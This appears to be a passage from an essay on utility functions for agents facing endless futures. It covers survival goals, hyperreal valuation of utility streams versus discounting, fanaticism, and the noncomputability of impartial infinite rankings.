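Someone who answers no to Taylor's question may care most that the civilization never ends. Suppose utility is 1 if the civilization survives forever and 0 if it ever dies. A history in which it survives for t years and then dies has utility 0 however large t is, so utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the endless history.

This goal is still upper semicontinuous, like the goal of never pressing the button, so a best policy exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts.

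Suppose a civilization's yearly risk of extinction starts at 1%. If the risk halves every year, the civilization survives forever with probability about 0.98, but if the risk stays at 1%, that probability is 0. A best policy therefore reduces the risk fast enough to leave a positive probability of surviving forever.

But if no policy can bring the yearly risk below one in 10,000, every policy has an expected utility of 0, so the agent is indifferent between protecting the civilization and destroying it tomorrow. We can fix this by giving a civilization that lasts T years a utility of (1 − 0.9999^T)/2 and an endless one a utility of 1. Longer survival is then always better, every finite lifespan is worth less than half as much as an endless one, and a best policy still exists.

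No record can confirm that the civilization will survive forever, so pure survival also falls outside the guarantees of PAC learning. A learner that simulates a policy for 1,000 years will almost certainly miss a yearly risk of one in a million, even though that risk lowers the policy's value from 1 to 0.

Unlike the learner, which can restart its simulation after each death, a civilization can't start over, so it has to judge many of its risks without having seen them happen.

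### Infinite values instead of discounting

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) argues that it is premature to bound utility or discount the future because infinite sums diverge. Both methods change how we rank finite outcomes. For example, an annual discount factor of 0.9999 makes one happy life now better than two equally happy lives in 10,000 years, because each later life counts for only 0.37. On this view, we should improve the theory of infinite sums rather than change our values.

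The problem also arises for people who aren't certain that the future is endless. As the paper points out, uncertainty about a constant risk of extinction can make the expected length of the future infinite. Suppose the yearly risk, h, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%. For a given h, the expected number of years is about 1/h, and the average of 1/h over this range is infinite.

The paper's alternative uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal values. Each sequence of real numbers defines a hyperreal, and two sequences define the same one if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Every set that omits only finitely many positions is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. The overlap of two large sets is also large, and exactly one of any set and its complement is large.

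The value of a stream is the hyperreal defined by its running totals. One unit of utility every year gives the totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, which define the infinite number ω. Two units every year are worth 2ω. If the first year is worth 0 and every later year is worth 1, the stream is worth ω − 1, so losing one year's utility still lowers the value.

These values satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply because the values aren't real numbers. The ranking isn't continuous, because a history with one good day has value 1 however late that day comes, while a history with no good days has value 0.

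On this account, the answer to Taylor's question is no. A civilization that lasts t good years is worth t, which is infinitely less than ω. But this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless civilization better than a guarantee of any finite number of good years. The paper acknowledges this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, and doesn't claim to solve it. Ranking the gamble this way also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which even the button function satisfies.

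Impartiality can also require extreme sacrifices. Lauwers reports an objection by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who considered an investment that requires a large sacrifice from the first generation but benefits all later ones forever. If the gains are summed as hyperreals, 0.001 units a year is worth 0.001ω, an infinite amount, which justifies a loss of a million units today. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the same gains are worth only about 10 units. Some people might therefore favour discounting even if infinite sums caused no difficulty.

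### Computing the hyperreal ranking

*Evaluating the Infinite* doesn't discuss whether a program could use its method. Some comparisons depend on which ultrafilter is chosen. Suppose an agent gains 1, loses 2, gains 3, loses 4 and so on, so that the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... This stream is better than nothing if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and worse if it contains the set of even positions. The paper notes that nobody can specify a free ultrafilter in finitely many words, so a programmer couldn't write one into a program.

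No oracle makes a complete ranking limit computable if the ranking satisfies finite anonymity and a suitable Pareto condition. Lauwers and William Zame independently proved that every such ranking is non-constructive, and Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that it can't be measurable. If a program's outputs converged to the right answer for every pair of streams, the ranking would be measurable, even if the program used an oracle. Greinecker and Nielsen later found a counterexample to another theorem in Zame's paper, but it doesn't affect the result about measurability.

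The paper's preferred approach is to accept only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. This gives the same ranking as the overtaking criterion, under which one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some time on. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function preserves this ranking, whatever topology we use. So no program can represent the ranking by printing a utility for each stream.

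A program that only compares streams also fails, for the same reason as with "press infinitely often". We can keep it from ever settling whether a stream overtakes a stream of zeros by alternating gains and losses of 1 and adding zeros after each until the program's guess changes.

Some cases are easier. If both streams eventually repeat, and the program is given the repeating patterns, it can compare them in finitely many steps. If one stream overtakes the other, a program that compares the totals to date will eventually give the right answer and never change it. But the program can't determine when its answer has become final, because a large loss may still come.

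Hyperreal values don't guarantee a best policy either. If a wine improves forever, its owner still has no best day to drink it, because the wine would be better a day later. The paper sets aside such puzzles about infinite choice.

Its criticism of discounting is strongest against people who discount only to make infinite sums finite. An agent that needs a computable utility function has a different reason for giving late years less weight, and hyperreal sums don't remove it. The agent could still avoid geometric discounting by adding up utility over the first million years with equal weights and ignoring everything afterwards. For futures that end within a million years, this gives the same ranking as the hyperreal sum. However late the agent set the cutoff, it would be indifferent to everything after that year.
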